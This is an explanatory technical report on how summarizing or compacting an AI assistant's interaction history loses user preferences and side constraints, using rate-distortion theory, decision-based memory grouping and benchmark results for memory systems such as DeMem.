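# How lossy compression of interaction history limits an assistant's grasp of what users want

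## Why assistants compress what users tell them

An AI assistant is a program built around a language model that answers a user's requests and often acts for the user, for example by drafting and sending email, editing files or booking travel. To do this well, it has to consider what the user said earlier, sometimes months earlier. Most assistants work from something shorter than the full record, such as a summary of the conversation, a set of extracted notes or a profile of the user. This compression is lossy, meaning that nobody could rebuild the original from the result. Engineers who compress photographs and music know fairly well which details people won't miss. Nobody knows this as well for the details that reveal a user's wishes, and a remark that looked incidental in March may determine which action is right in June.

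In this report, the *history* is everything the user and the assistant have exchanged so far, including the assistant's calls to other software (such as an inbox search) and the results. The *memory state* is whatever the assistant carries forward in place of the full history. The *compressor* is the procedure, usually a language model with a prompt, that turns the history into a memory state.

Over the first few weeks, a user might give an email assistant 20 instructions, such as "archive receipts", "never accept meetings before ten", "sign with my first name only" and "do nothing until I approve". Each amounts to a yes or a no, and knowing one doesn't help in guessing another. The user gives each instruction once, amid a lot of talk about other things.

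### Tokens and the context window

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each of which can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English: one token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

The *context window* is all the text a model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares it to working memory. During a conversation, the software around the model sends the whole exchange again at every turn. The user's messages, the replies, tool results, attached documents and tool descriptions all take up room in the window. For an email assistant, most of that text is other people's emails, and the user's own sentences are only a small part.

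Context windows have become very large. Anthropic lists a million tokens for its current models, and OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, a third more than *War and Peace*. The email user's 20 preferences, at fifteen words each, take about 400 tokens. A million-token window could hold them 2,500 times over, which raises the question of why assistants compress what users tell them.

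### Why a longer window does not settle the matter

One reason assistants compress history is cost. Because the software resends the history at every turn, the total amount of text the model processes grows with the square of the number of turns. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens (a request, a few emails, a reply) and the conversation runs to 250 turns. The history is then 500,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 63 million. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for Anthropic's most capable generally available model, so the reading costs about $500. Providers reduce this cost with caching, which reuses stored computation for text the model has already processed. Cached text costs $0.20 per million tokens for the same model, and if the cache covers everything except the newest turn, the bill falls below $20. OpenAI, however, doubles the input price of any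 GPT-6 Astra request above 272,000 tokens.

The cost of running the hardware is a stronger reason to compress than the list prices are, and someone has to pay it whether or not it appears on the customer's bill. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured how fast three models with public weights could generate text on rented chips, and converted the speeds into costs. Each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

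The same paper contains the best evidence that compression does little harm. Belcak and colleagues ran two strong models on six benchmarks of long tasks, mostly programming and research. Each time the context reached a threshold between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens, they replaced it with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Scores changed by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points compared with runs that kept the full history. This result bears only partly on users' wishes, because the software gave the model the original task again, word for word, after every compaction, so the main statement of what the user wanted was never compressed. Preferences that a user mentions in passing over several weeks are not preserved this way. One of the benchmarks has a simulated user who supplies information as the conversation goes on, and scores held up there too, though over a single conversation.

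Models also use text less reliably as they are given more of it, a decline that Anthropic and others call *context rot*. The decline is much smaller in the newest models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 96.3% on a test of finding passages among 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for the company's previous model. Other current models still lose accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens on the tests in *General Decision Models* (2026). The cause may be competing information in the text rather than its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found that small models easily handled long stretches of neutral padding but failed when the padding contained rival answers to the same question, which are common in an inbox.

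A context window covers only one conversation, so each new conversation starts with an empty window. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) points out that an assistant that is supposed to know its user must therefore carry something across. Loading every past conversation works for a while, but at 20 exchanges a day of 2,000 tokens each, the email assistant fills a million-token window in 25 days.

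Storage is cheap, so an assistant could keep everything and let the model search it. Belcak and colleagues propose this, using the example of an agent that tosses coins and must later report the result of a particular toss. Any summary of fixed size will eventually lose the answer, while a searchable log never will. OpenAI has built something similar into Codex, its programming assistant, which can search earlier context windows. Keeping a log helps because it makes mistakes in summarizing reversible. But the assistant can still miss what the log contains, because the model needs a reason to search and a query to search with. An assistant about to send a routine reply, for example, has no cue that a message from weeks ago forbids sending anything without approval.

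### From wishes to actions

Four letters describe the whole process. W is what the user wants, H the history, M the memory state and A the assistant's action:

W → H → M → A

The history reflects, in part, what the user wants. The compressor turns the history into a memory state, and the assistant acts on that state. (Colaco and Lahjouji use much the same scheme, with different letters, for every kind of memory a language model has.) The scheme rests on a strong assumption that each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. If two users' histories differ only in that one user wrote "do nothing until I approve", and the compressor drops that sentence, the assistant receives the same text for both and cannot treat them differently, however capable the model is. The scheme leaves out the user's latest message, which reaches the model without passing through the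 compressor, and the assistant's option to ask when in doubt, which adds to the history.

A wish can be lost at any of the arrows, and some are lost because the user never states them. The simulated users in *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping-style assistance, have preferences marked "only reveal if mentioned", which they withhold until the assistant proposes something related. Real people do the same without being instructed to. The email user may not realize they dislike exclamation marks until they see a draft with three of them. A bigger memory can't recover a preference the user never stated, but asking a question or showing a draft might bring it out.

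Users state other wishes, but the assistant doesn't keep them. The compressor has to write its summary before anyone knows what the assistant will need next, and *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) traces compaction failures in programming and web-browsing agents to this. About 90% of the failures it found were omissions, and in the rest the summary had altered or invented something. In one case, the user had asked the agent to remove certain function calls from one file but leave them in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code by following it. Longer histories are also compressed more heavily. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu et al., 2026) found that summaries averaged 48% of the length of a 2,000-token history and only 3% of the length of a 96,000-token one.

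Finally, an assistant can have a wish *kept but not used*. *Context as an Environment* (2026) describes an agent with a searchable record of a user's past conversations. The user asked for help planning the route for a trip, and had once mentioned wanting to avoid tolls. This preference turned up in the agent's search results, but the agent ignored it because it had decided that the question was which mapping app the user liked. It then gathered careful evidence about that instead, and scored zero on all three grading criteria, all of which concerned tolls.

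These losses look alike to the user, who sees only that the assistant did the wrong thing. Researchers therefore need to measure *retention* (whether an item is still in the memory state) separately from *compliance* (whether the assistant's behaviour follows it). A test of behaviour alone cannot show whether to repair the compressor or the model that reads its output.

### Goals, preferences, side constraints and facts

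"What the user wants" covers several things. A goal is an outcome the user wants, such as getting the landlord to fix the boiler by Friday. A preference ranks the ways of reaching it, for example by favoring short replies over long ones. Whether a preference applies depends on the situation. Someone who likes short replies may well want a long one to go to a bereaved friend. *PairPref* (2026) tests this by keeping a preference and a request fixed and changing the situation, so that the assistant should follow the preference in one case and set it aside in the other, even though the user still holds it.

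A *side constraint* is a lasting instruction about how the assistant may do a task, such as "Do nothing until I approve." An assistant that weighs this instruction against the benefit of a quick reply has misunderstood it. Facts about the user, such as being in Lisbon until the 12th, are not wishes, but they can change which action serves the user best. *Preference-relevant information* is anything in the history that can do so, including side constraints and facts like these.

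Compression affects goals and side constraints differently. A goal comes up in nearly every exchange about the task, so if a summary omits it, things go wrong quickly and visibly. The user may state a side constraint, such as a rule that they must approve emails, only once, in the first week, and a summary can describe the work's progress well without mentioning it. The omission then goes unnoticed until the assistant has sent an email without approval. A tally of 20 yes/no items gives the approval rule the same weight as the rule about first names, though the user would consider the approval rule more important.

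### Measuring what survives

Saying how much of W reaches M takes four ideas from probability and information theory.

A *belief* is a probability distribution over something one cannot observe. Before the email user has said anything, a sensible belief might put the probability that the user wants to approve every message at 0.5.

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely. If each of the user's 20 preferences is the answer to such a question, it takes 20 bits to identify the user's combination of preferences among the 1,048,576 possible ones.

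*Entropy* is the average uncertainty in a belief, measured in bits. If yes and no seem equally likely answers to a question, the entropy is 1 bit. If nine users in ten want to approve their messages, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because the answer is seldom a surprise.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces, on average, the entropy of another. If the memory state records 12 of the 20 preferences correctly and contains nothing about the other eight, the mutual information between W and M, written I(W;M), is 12 bits.

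Three characters of plain text could hold these 20 bits if the user and assistant had agreed on the list of questions beforehand. They have not agreed on one, so the compressor has to pick 20 sentences out of perhaps half a million tokens without knowing which ones the next email will need.

This leaves open how much preference-relevant information survives in a memory state of a given size, and which errors grow with time. If the compressor loses the rule about first names, the user suffers the same small annoyance with each email until they repeat the rule, but the error doesn't grow. Other errors may compound. Belcak and colleagues note that an assistant loses more when it summarizes a history that already contains a summary than it did the first time. An assistant that has misread its user also goes on to act in ways that shape what the user says next. There is little direct evidence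 on which errors grow. Colaco and Lahjouji, surveying the research on memory compression, found that almost nobody measures what happens when an agent compacts the same memory repeatedly.

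## How few bits can carry a user's wishes

The email user's 20 preferences come to 20 bits, so an assistant whose memory state holds only ten will get some of them wrong. *Rate-distortion theory*, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives the lowest error rate that any compressor could achieve with ten bits.

### The rate-distortion function

The theory starts from a measure of loss. Write Ŵ for the assistant's guess at what the user wants, and d(W, Ŵ) for the loss the user suffers when the assistant acts on that guess. For now, let the loss be the share of the 20 preferences that the guess gets wrong. The *distortion* D is the average loss, and the *rate* R is the number of bits the memory state carries. The *rate-distortion function* is

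R(D) = the minimum of I(W; Ŵ), over all ways of producing Ŵ from W with an average loss of at most D.

Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, describe R(D) as the number of bits one must retain, on average, to keep the loss within D. The function can also be inverted to give the lowest loss achievable with a given number of bits.

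Claude Shannon proved in 1959 that no compressor can hold the average loss to D with fewer than this minimum of R(D) bits. He also proved that some compressor can do so with slightly more, provided it compresses many cases together.

Suppose that the compressor can see W itself, that each preference is as likely to be a yes as a no, and that the user cares about all 20 equally. Then

R(D) = 20(1 − h(D)), where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

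Here h(D) is the entropy of a yes/no question when one answer has probability D. Before reading its memory, the assistant is 1 bit uncertain about each preference. If its guess after reading is wrong with probability D, it is still h(D) bits uncertain. The memory has to supply the difference, 1 − h(D) bits, for each of the 20 preferences. Ten bits of memory provide half a bit per preference, so h(D) is 0.5 and D is about 0.11. The assistant will therefore get at least 11% of the preferences wrong, or about two of the 20.

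The obvious way to use ten bits is to store ten preferences exactly and guess the other ten. Half the guesses will be wrong, so the assistant gets five of the 20 wrong, or 25%. The gap between this method and the theoretical limit is wide at every size in between:

| Bits in memory | Wrong if the assistant stores some preferences and guesses the rest | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
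| 5 | 37.5% | 21% |
| 10 | 25% | 11% |
| 15 | 12.5% | 4% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

Ten bits can be put to better use than storing ten answers. With one bit for three yes/no preferences, storing one preference and guessing the other two gets 67% right on average. Recording the majority answer and assuming it for all three gets 75% right, because at least two always match it. Ambainis, Leung and colleagues (2008), in *Quantum Random Access Codes with Shared Randomness*, proved that this majority rule is the best use of a single bit for any number of yes/no answers. The email assistant could apply it to five groups of three preferences and store the remaining five exactly, which would take ten bits and leave 19% wrong on average.

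Better codes come closer to 11%, but with only 20 preferences none can reach it. Ten bits allow 1,024 different notes, which have to cover 1,048,576 combinations of preferences, so each note stands for 1,024 combinations on average. Only one combination matches any guess exactly, 20 differ in one place and 190 differ in two. Even at best, then, the other 813 of a note's 1,024 combinations differ from the assistant's guess in three or more places. The average number of errors is therefore at least about 2.8, or 14%. To reach 11%, a compressor would have to code many users' preferences jointly, but assistants keep a separate memory for each user.

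The approval rule matters more to the user than the other 19 preferences, and storing it exactly takes one bit. With the remaining nine bits, the limit for the other preferences rises only from 11% to 12%. But minimizing loss favors this choice only if the measure of loss reflects how much each mistake harms the user.

The number of bits needed also depends on how evenly users split on each question. For a yes/no preference whose rarer answer has probability α, Kipnis, Rini and Goldsmith (2015), in *Indirect Rate-Distortion Function of a Binary i.i.d Source*, give the general formula R(D) = h(α) − h(D). Suppose nine users in ten give the same answer to each of the 20 questions. The 20 answers together then have an entropy of only 9.4 bits, and an assistant with no memory can get 90% right by always guessing the common answer. All its errors fall on the answers where the user differs from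 the majority, which are the ones the user had most reason to mention.

In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) found a similar shift toward the average in a simulated agent that chose among three options and was penalized for the information it used. As the penalty increased, the agent stopped trying options that might turn out best and settled on the one with the highest expected reward.

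All these figures assume that the compressor and the reader have the correct odds. Nobody has reliable data on what email users want or which wishes go together. Someone who wants to approve every email probably wants to approve payments as well, and a compressor that used this link could save part of a bit. If its odds are wrong, it will allocate bits to the wrong preferences.

### Compressing evidence about wishes

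A real compressor never sees W. It sees H, which is only evidence about W. The *data-processing inequality* sets a limit on what it can do with this evidence. If M depends on W only through H, then

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; H) and I(W; M) ≤ I(H; M).

A memory state can't hold more information about the user's wishes than the history did. It also can't hold more about those wishes than it holds about the history, which is at most the memory state's size in bits. Rewriting the notes or reflecting on them may make the information easier to use, but can't add any.

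In 1962 Dobrushin and Tsybakov studied how to compress something that one can observe only through noise. Engineers now call this the *indirect* or *remote* source problem. The solution is to treat the history as the thing to compress, but to change the measure of loss. For a history h and a guess ŵ, the new loss is

d̄(h, ŵ) = E[d(W, ŵ) | H = h].

This is the loss from the guess, averaged over everything the user might want and weighted by how likely each possibility is given the history. The rate is again the minimum of I(H; Ŵ) subject to an average loss of at most D. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) gives a modern proof that this minimum is the true limit, by applying Shannon's theorem to the history.

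Witsenhausen (1980), in *Indirect rate distortion problems*, showed that the reduction follows from a simple principle about conditional expectations. His version also allows for noise after the decoder, which for an assistant would mean a reader that recovers a preference correctly but sometimes misapplies it. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources*, apply the same approach to meaning in general, which they model as a hidden state that one can only infer from observations.

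The reduction is exact for average loss over long blocks, but according to *Nonasymptotic noisy lossy source coding* (2014), it incorrectly predicts how quickly the chance of an unusually large loss shrinks as the blocks get longer. Users may well care more about that chance than about the average, since one unauthorized email can do more harm than a year of wrong signatures.

Noisy evidence makes a small memory worse in two ways. Suppose the history gives the wrong impression of one preference in ten, perhaps because the user was joking or spoke loosely. For a preference with even odds and a probability p of a wrong impression, Kipnis and colleagues give

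R(D) = 1 − h((D − p)/(1 − 2p)).

With this noise in the evidence, the lowest possible error using ten bits for 20 preferences is 19%, compared with 11% for clean evidence. Even an unlimited memory would leave 10% wrong, and each extra bit reduces the error by less than it would without the noise.

Many preferences are matters of degree, such as how formal a reply should be. Let W be a user's position on such a scale, normally distributed across users with mean 0 and variance 1. The user makes four relevant remarks, each equal to W plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The loss is the squared error of the assistant's guess of W.

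The best estimate of W from the four remarks is their sum divided by five. (Dividing by five instead of four pulls the estimate slightly towards the average user.) Its average squared error is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the estimate itself varies between users with variance 0.8. The compressor then has to store this estimate. With R bits, ideal coding can reduce the error in storing a normally distributed number to 2^(−2R) times its variance. The total error is therefore

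D = 0.2 + 0.8 × 2^(−2R).

With no memory, the error is 1. One bit reduces it to 0.4, two bits to 0.25 and three to 0.21. The error can't fall below 0.2, however large the memory, because that part comes from what the user never made clear. These figures again assume ideal coding over many users. For a single user, one bit can record little more than whether the estimate is above or below average, which gives an error of 0.49 instead of 0.4.

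The split into two terms holds for any source under squared error. *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* (2024) explains that compressing the evidence then amounts to compressing the best estimate of W. A compressor that works this way records what the four remarks jointly suggest, for example "likes fairly informal replies", rather than the remarks themselves. If a fifth remark might come later, the note should also record how much evidence supports the estimate, so that the assistant can weigh the new remark properly.

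The formula also shows when a bigger memory stops helping much. With four remarks and two bits, the error is 0.25, and unlimited memory would only reduce it to 0.2. Four more remarks from the user would reduce it to 0.17 with the same two bits. For a preference like this one, once the assistant has a couple of bits, it gains more by asking the user than by remembering the old remarks more exactly.

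### Summarizing before the next request is known

An assistant seldom needs all of a user's preferences at once. To answer a meeting invitation, it needs the rule about mornings but not the one about signatures. If the compressor had advance notice that the next request would be a meeting invitation, it could store that rule in one bit, and the assistant would answer correctly every time.

The compressor usually has to write the summary before it's clear which preference the assistant will need. *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, by Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, gives a minimum size for such a summary. Most of the paper concerns quantum memory, but this theorem is about ordinary bits. If a reader can recover any one of m independent yes/no answers with probability p, the memory must have at least (1 − h(p))m bits, where h is the binary entropy function.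 For 20 preferences and 89% accuracy, the minimum is ten bits, the same as for keeping the whole list at that accuracy, even if the assistant will need only one of the preferences.

*Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009) gives a simple explanation. If a memory lets the reader predict an answer correctly with probability p, it reduces the uncertainty about that answer from 1 bit to h(p) bits, so it must contain at least 1 − h(p) bits about it. Because the answers are independent, the memory must contain at least the sum of these amounts, even when some answers need to be more reliable than others.

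If it is known before compression which of the 20 preferences will matter, a single bit of memory is enough for a perfect answer. Otherwise, the best use of that bit is to record the majority value across all 20, and the assistant will be right 59% of the time.

Colaco and Lahjouji derive a more general limit, which applies to text summaries and to a model's internal caches alike. Suppose the memory holds B bits, the answer is one of N possibilities, and u is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, in bits, once one knows the request. Then the probability of error is at least

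(u − B − 1) / log₂ N.

A six-digit booking number carries 19.9 bits if every number is equally likely, so a memory with nine bits will get it wrong at least half the time. For a yes/no preference, such as whether the assistant needs approval before sending, u is at most 1, so the bound is never positive and rules nothing out.

Colaco and Lahjouji also estimate how many extra bits are needed when the history is compressed before the request is known. Their estimate is roughly the entropy of the request, which is 4.3 bits for 20 equally likely requests. This is too low for the email user. One bit gives a perfect answer when the compressor knows the request, so by their estimate about 5.3 bits should be enough when it does not. But by the theorem on recovering any one answer, 5.3 bits leave an error of at least 21%, and a perfect answer takes all 20 bits. The 4.3 bits make more sense as the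 amount of information needed to tell the compressor which request has come in. That is a small amount, which is a good reason to keep the full history and compress it again once the request arrives.

Experiments suggest that compression works better when the compressor has access to the request. In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) studied compressors that shorten a prompt before a language model reads it along with a question. They measured rate as the share of tokens kept and distortion as the error in the model's answer. In Shannon's theory, the designer chooses both the compressor and the reader. Nagle and colleagues treated the reader, here the language model, as fixed, which is closer to how people build assistants. They showed that solving a linear program then gives the best possible compressor.

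The program is practical only for tiny prompts. Because their reader has a 32,000-token vocabulary, an exact calculation was infeasible for prompts longer than about two tokens. Their main test therefore used strings of four to ten zeros and ones, with seven questions such as "Is the binary string a palindrome?" Most existing methods fell far short of the best possible result. Only the team's own Adaptive QuerySelect, which uses the question and varies how many tokens it keeps, beat the best compressor that doesn't use the question.

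The team also tested compressors that only delete tokens, using ten short English prompts with four questions each. The best compressor given the question led to much better answers than the full prompt did, with about 70% fewer tokens. The best one without the question also beat the full prompt, but could cut only about 40% of the tokens. Deleting text improved the answers because this reader made poor use of the full prompt. It added no information, so the result is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits only how much information the text contains.

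The longest of those prompts had 15 tokens, so the percentages are a poor guide to results for months of email. For longer texts, Nagle and colleagues could only approximate the best compressor. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, they still found that existing methods fell far short of what a compressor could achieve by using the question well.

### Whether the budget is the problem

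Real memory states are far larger than ten bits. For example, if a summary can have up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token can carry log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. The whole summary can then carry about 16,600 bits, far more than the 20 needed for the email user's preferences.

That comparison is a little unfair, because without an agreed list of questions, a summary must include the questions as well as the answers. If there are a million instructions that a user might give or withhold, naming one takes about 20 bits and recording the answer takes one more. All 20 preferences then need 420 bits, only 2.5% of the summary's capacity. Even if readable English used a tenth of that capacity, the preferences would fit almost four times over. So capacity alone rarely explains why a 1,000-token summary omits a preference such as the approval rule.

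One reason is that ordinary sentences are an inefficient code. Written out, the 20 preferences take about 400 of the summary's 1,000 tokens, and 50 such preferences would leave no room for the state of the work, which the summary also has to record. Terser notes help up to a point, but "Short replies", which takes only a few tokens, omits the exception for a bereaved friend.

How loss is measured probably matters more. Asking a language model to summarize a conversation is asking for something like a faithful account of what happened. In a history of 500,000 tokens, the sentences that state the 20 preferences make up 0.08% of the text. If every part of the conversation counts equally, omitting all of those sentences adds almost nothing to the measured loss, however much it harms the user.

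A 1,000-token summary of that history keeps one token in 500. If the compressor chose sentences at random, the approval rule would have about a 0.2% chance of surviving. Compressors do much better because many instructions, such as "Do nothing until I approve", are easy to recognize. A fact such as being in Lisbon until the 12th is easier to miss.

Preparing for every possible request uses up even a large budget. At an error rate of 11%, each yes/no detail takes half a bit, so 16,600 bits could cover about 33,000 details with perfect coding. Half a million tokens of email can easily contain more than that, including who wrote to whom, on which day, with what attachments, and whether anyone replied. To stay within its budget, the compressor has to predict which details could never change what the assistant should do, and leave them out.

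## Which histories an assistant can safely treat alike

A detail is safe to leave out if the assistant would serve the user just as well without it. The share of preferences an assistant gets wrong is a poor guide to which details are safe to omit, because it gives a rule about approvals the same weight as a rule about signatures, even if forgetting the approval rule would serve the user much worse.

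*Decision distortion* measures how much worse the assistant's chosen action serves the user than the best action would have. No compressor can calculate this loss before the request arrives. Colaco and Lahjouji describe compressors' current criteria, such as a model's assessment of importance, as stand-ins for it.

### Learning only what changes the action

*Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) used decision distortion to choose what an agent should try to find out. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options whose average rewards it doesn't know. It can work out a *learning target*, an action that is good enough and takes less information to identify than the best option. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) gives the example of learning Go on a phone. Learning to play perfectly would take far too long, so the designer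 may settle for much weaker play that takes much less learning.

Write E for everything the agent doesn't know about its environment, A* for the best action and Ã for the target. The agent picks the target that minimizes

I(E; Ã) + β × the average of (reward of A* − reward of Ã)².

The first term is the number of bits the agent has to learn about the environment, and the second is the distortion. The designer sets β, and a higher value makes the agent aim for an option closer to the best one. The agent recomputes this target as evidence comes in. In simulations, some with 250 options, suitable values of β led it to the best option sooner than Thompson sampling, a standard method that aims for the best option from the start.

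An assistant's memory can save space in the same way. Recording a user's favorite among eight equally likely levels of formality takes 3 bits. If being one level off hardly matters, the assistant needs only the second, fifth and seventh levels, and recording which of those to use takes less than 1.6 bits.

### The forgetting boundary

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) applies decision distortion to the memory of language agents. Fix a request from the user. An encoder reads the history and the request, then chooses one of K possible memory states. The assistant acts on that state and the request alone. Let μ(h, a) be a number between 0 and 1 for how well action a serves a user with history h, and let μ*(h) be the value of the best action. The *suboptimality gap* of an action is

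Δ(h, a) = μ*(h) − μ(h, a).

A set of histories can share one memory state, with a loss of at most ε for each, if and only if a single action a has Δ(h, a) ≤ ε for every history h in the set. The paper calls this the *exact forgetting boundary*. It follows almost directly from the definition of loss, because an assistant always takes the same action when given the same memory state and request. The histories don't have to read alike, and the other actions don't have to have similar values.

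Suppose a client emails to ask whether Thursday's call can move to Friday, and the assistant works for one of three users. Ana's history is several weeks of scheduling. Ben's is identical except for one added sentence, "Do nothing until I approve." Chloe's is mostly about building work on her house, but she once said that clients shouldn't hear from her until she has read the message. The values below are invented for illustration.

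| History | Send a reply | Show a draft and wait | Leave it unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chloe | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Ben's and Chloe's histories can share a memory state without loss because showing a draft is best for both users, even though the histories have almost no wording in common. A compressor that groups histories by wording would instead merge Ana's and Ben's, which are nearly identical, but any action those two share results in a loss of at least 0.4 for one of them.

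With only one memory state, the safest choice is to show everyone a draft, which gives Ana a loss of 0.4 and the others no loss. The best choice can differ if the aim is a low average loss. Suppose that 90% of histories are like Ana's, 5% like Ben's and 5% like Chloe's. Always sending without approval then has an average loss of 0.08, compared with 0.36 for always showing a draft. The paper's main theorems concern the worst case, which protects Ben. Its appendix also gives an average version, in which a serious loss to a rare user has little effect on the result.

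### How many memory states are enough

For a given request, the *covering number* at ε is the smallest number of groups into which all the histories can be divided so that each group has a single action that loses at most ε for every history in it. An assistant with K memory states can keep every loss within ε if K is at least the covering number. The *packing number* is the size of the largest set of histories in which no two have such an action in common. If the packing number is greater than K, two of those histories must share a state, and at least one of the two users loses more than ε.

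A memory that avoids this must carry at least log₂ of the packing number in bits. In the email example, with ε = 0.1, both numbers are two. The assistant therefore needs one bit, which records whether the user wants to see the reply first. (The paper states its packing bounds for pairs that lose more than 2ε, but its proofs also work for ε, which makes the bounds stronger.)

The packing number and the covering number can differ, because histories that are compatible in pairs may not be compatible as a group. Suppose the assistant has to propose a day for a meeting. One user can do Monday or Tuesday, another Tuesday or Wednesday, and a third Monday or Wednesday. Any two of them share a day, but no day suits all three, so the packing number is one and the covering number is two. A compressor that checks histories only in pairs could merge all three, leaving the assistant with no action that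 suits every user.

Deciding whether K states can keep the loss within ε is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The proof uses set cover, the problem of deciding whether K sets from a given collection can cover every element. Each history is an element, and each action is the set of histories it suits. K memory states then suffice without loss exactly when K of the sets cover every history. The problem is this hard even for someone who knows the value of every action.

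The difficulty may not matter much in practice. On simulated problems with 20 cases, small enough to solve exactly, a quick approximate method came within 9% of the lowest possible loss with three memory states and matched it with eight. Finding the values in the table is the harder part.

### Learning which histories conflict

The paper's algorithm, DeMem, learns these values from feedback. It starts with a single memory state and splits a state only when it confirms a conflict from the data. A *context* is a history together with a request. For each action in each context, DeMem tracks the average reward so far and a range that very probably contains the true value. If every action would lose more than ε in at least one of two contexts, even under the most favorable values in those ranges, DeMem marks the pair as unable to share a state.

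From time to time, it uses the marks to sort the contexts into at most K groups. If K is too small to separate every marked pair, it lets pairs with milder conflicts share a group. Between sortings, it treats each group as a single case and picks the action whose value could plausibly be highest.

*Regret* is the total reward lost over T decisions, compared with always taking the best action. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, DeMem's regret is at most

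Tε̄ + √(nKT) + nNB.

Here ε̄ is an upper bound on the loss within any group, n is the number of actions, N is the number of different contexts DeMem has encountered, and B is the number of times it tries each action in each context before relying on its estimates. The first term is the loss from compression, which grows for as long as the assistant works because a history in the wrong group keeps leading to worse results for the user. The second is the loss from learning what works for each group, and its average per decision shrinks over time. The paper proves that no method with K states can avoid these two losses in the worst case, although the best one would have the lowest achievable loss in place of ε̄.

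The third term accounts for testing, and it can be very large. Telling Ana's history from Ben's means detecting a loss of 0.4 when the tolerance is 0.1. At 95% confidence, after 10,000 decisions, DeMem's rule requires over 2,000 trials of each action in each history, so the assistant would have to send over 2,000 emails for Ben without approval.

DeMem uses a less demanding test on benchmarks because they ask each question only once. Each memory state is a slot that holds a short text summary. A language model answers two questions from each of several candidate slots, and judge models score the answers against reference answers. DeMem splits a slot if no single candidate yields good answers to both questions. To answer a question, it picks the slot whose text is most similar to the question and gives the model only that slot. The main experiments allowed ten slots. The choice among them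 carries only 3.3 bits, but the text inside them carries far more, so the theorems about K don't limit this system directly.

### Results on benchmarks

In tests on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, similar wording was a poor guide to which histories belong together. For 1,000 pairs of questions, the researchers compared how similar the related passages were with how well a model could answer both questions from their combined evidence, cut to a fixed length. The rank correlation was 0.103, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This tests whether the evidence for two answers fits into one memory state, which is a looser condition than having one action that serves both.

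When each method could pass on the same amount of text, DeMem recovered 83% of the passages needed for an answer. Retrieval by similarity recovered 66%, and a selector that already knew the right passages recovered 89%. DeMem also had the highest overall scores, compared here with retrieval, the full history and three other memory systems:

| Method | LoCoMo score, GPT-4o-mini | LoCoMo score, GPT-4.1-mini |
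|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 57.0% | 61.4% |
| Retrieval by similarity | 63.7% | 69.3% |
| Full history | 68.1% | 76.3% |
| EMem-G | 73.7% | 81.2% |
| Mnemis | 88.8% | 90.6% |
| DeMem | 91.1% | 92.0% |

The lead over the full history is large, though both answering models are far weaker than current ones. The lead over Mnemis is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was about four points. LoCoMo is also too imprecise to settle such small differences. *DolphinBench* (2026) cites an audit that found wrong reference answers for 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, and *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) notes that all 1,540 come from ten conversations.

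A system that keeps the raw record does about as well. In *Mnemon* (2026), a cheap model reads the record after the question arrives and passes on only what is needed to answer it. The system scored 91.7% with GPT-4.1-mini answering, though under a different grading setup.

An experiment that changed only how existing systems select evidence provides better evidence for grouping by decisions. Using DeMem's groups raised plain retrieval from 63.7% to 72.5%, and EMem-G from 73.7% to 79.9%. However, DeMem uses feedback to form its groups, and the original systems don't use that feedback. In a comparison with a different answering model, DeMem scored 49.0%, while two systems that also learn from feedback or from practice at managing memory scored 46.6% and 45.0%. Some of DeMem's larger leads may therefore come from the feedback.

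When DeMem split a slot, the conflict was real 85% of the time, but DeMem found only 63% of the real conflicts. The researchers prefer missed conflicts to needless splits because every split uses up a slot. This preference is wrong for side constraints, since failing to separate Ben from Ana does far more harm than wasting a slot.

### What fails for a real user

The forgetting boundary holds for any user, as long as one knows the values of the actions. DeMem's guarantees need more than that.

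The theory assumes the encoder has the request before it chooses a memory state. This is possible for an assistant that searches a full log, but not for one that has already replaced the log with a summary. To cover the email user's preferences, that summary needs 20 bits instead of one. DeMem also writes its summaries before the request arrives, and uses the request only to choose among them.

The guarantees also assume that contexts arrive independently and recur often enough to learn from. A real history grows with every message, so no context ever repeats exactly. N then grows as fast as T, and the bound on regret guarantees nothing. Nor are contexts independent, since the assistant's actions affect what comes next. For example, a user whose assistant has sent an unauthorized email will probably ask it to repair the damage.

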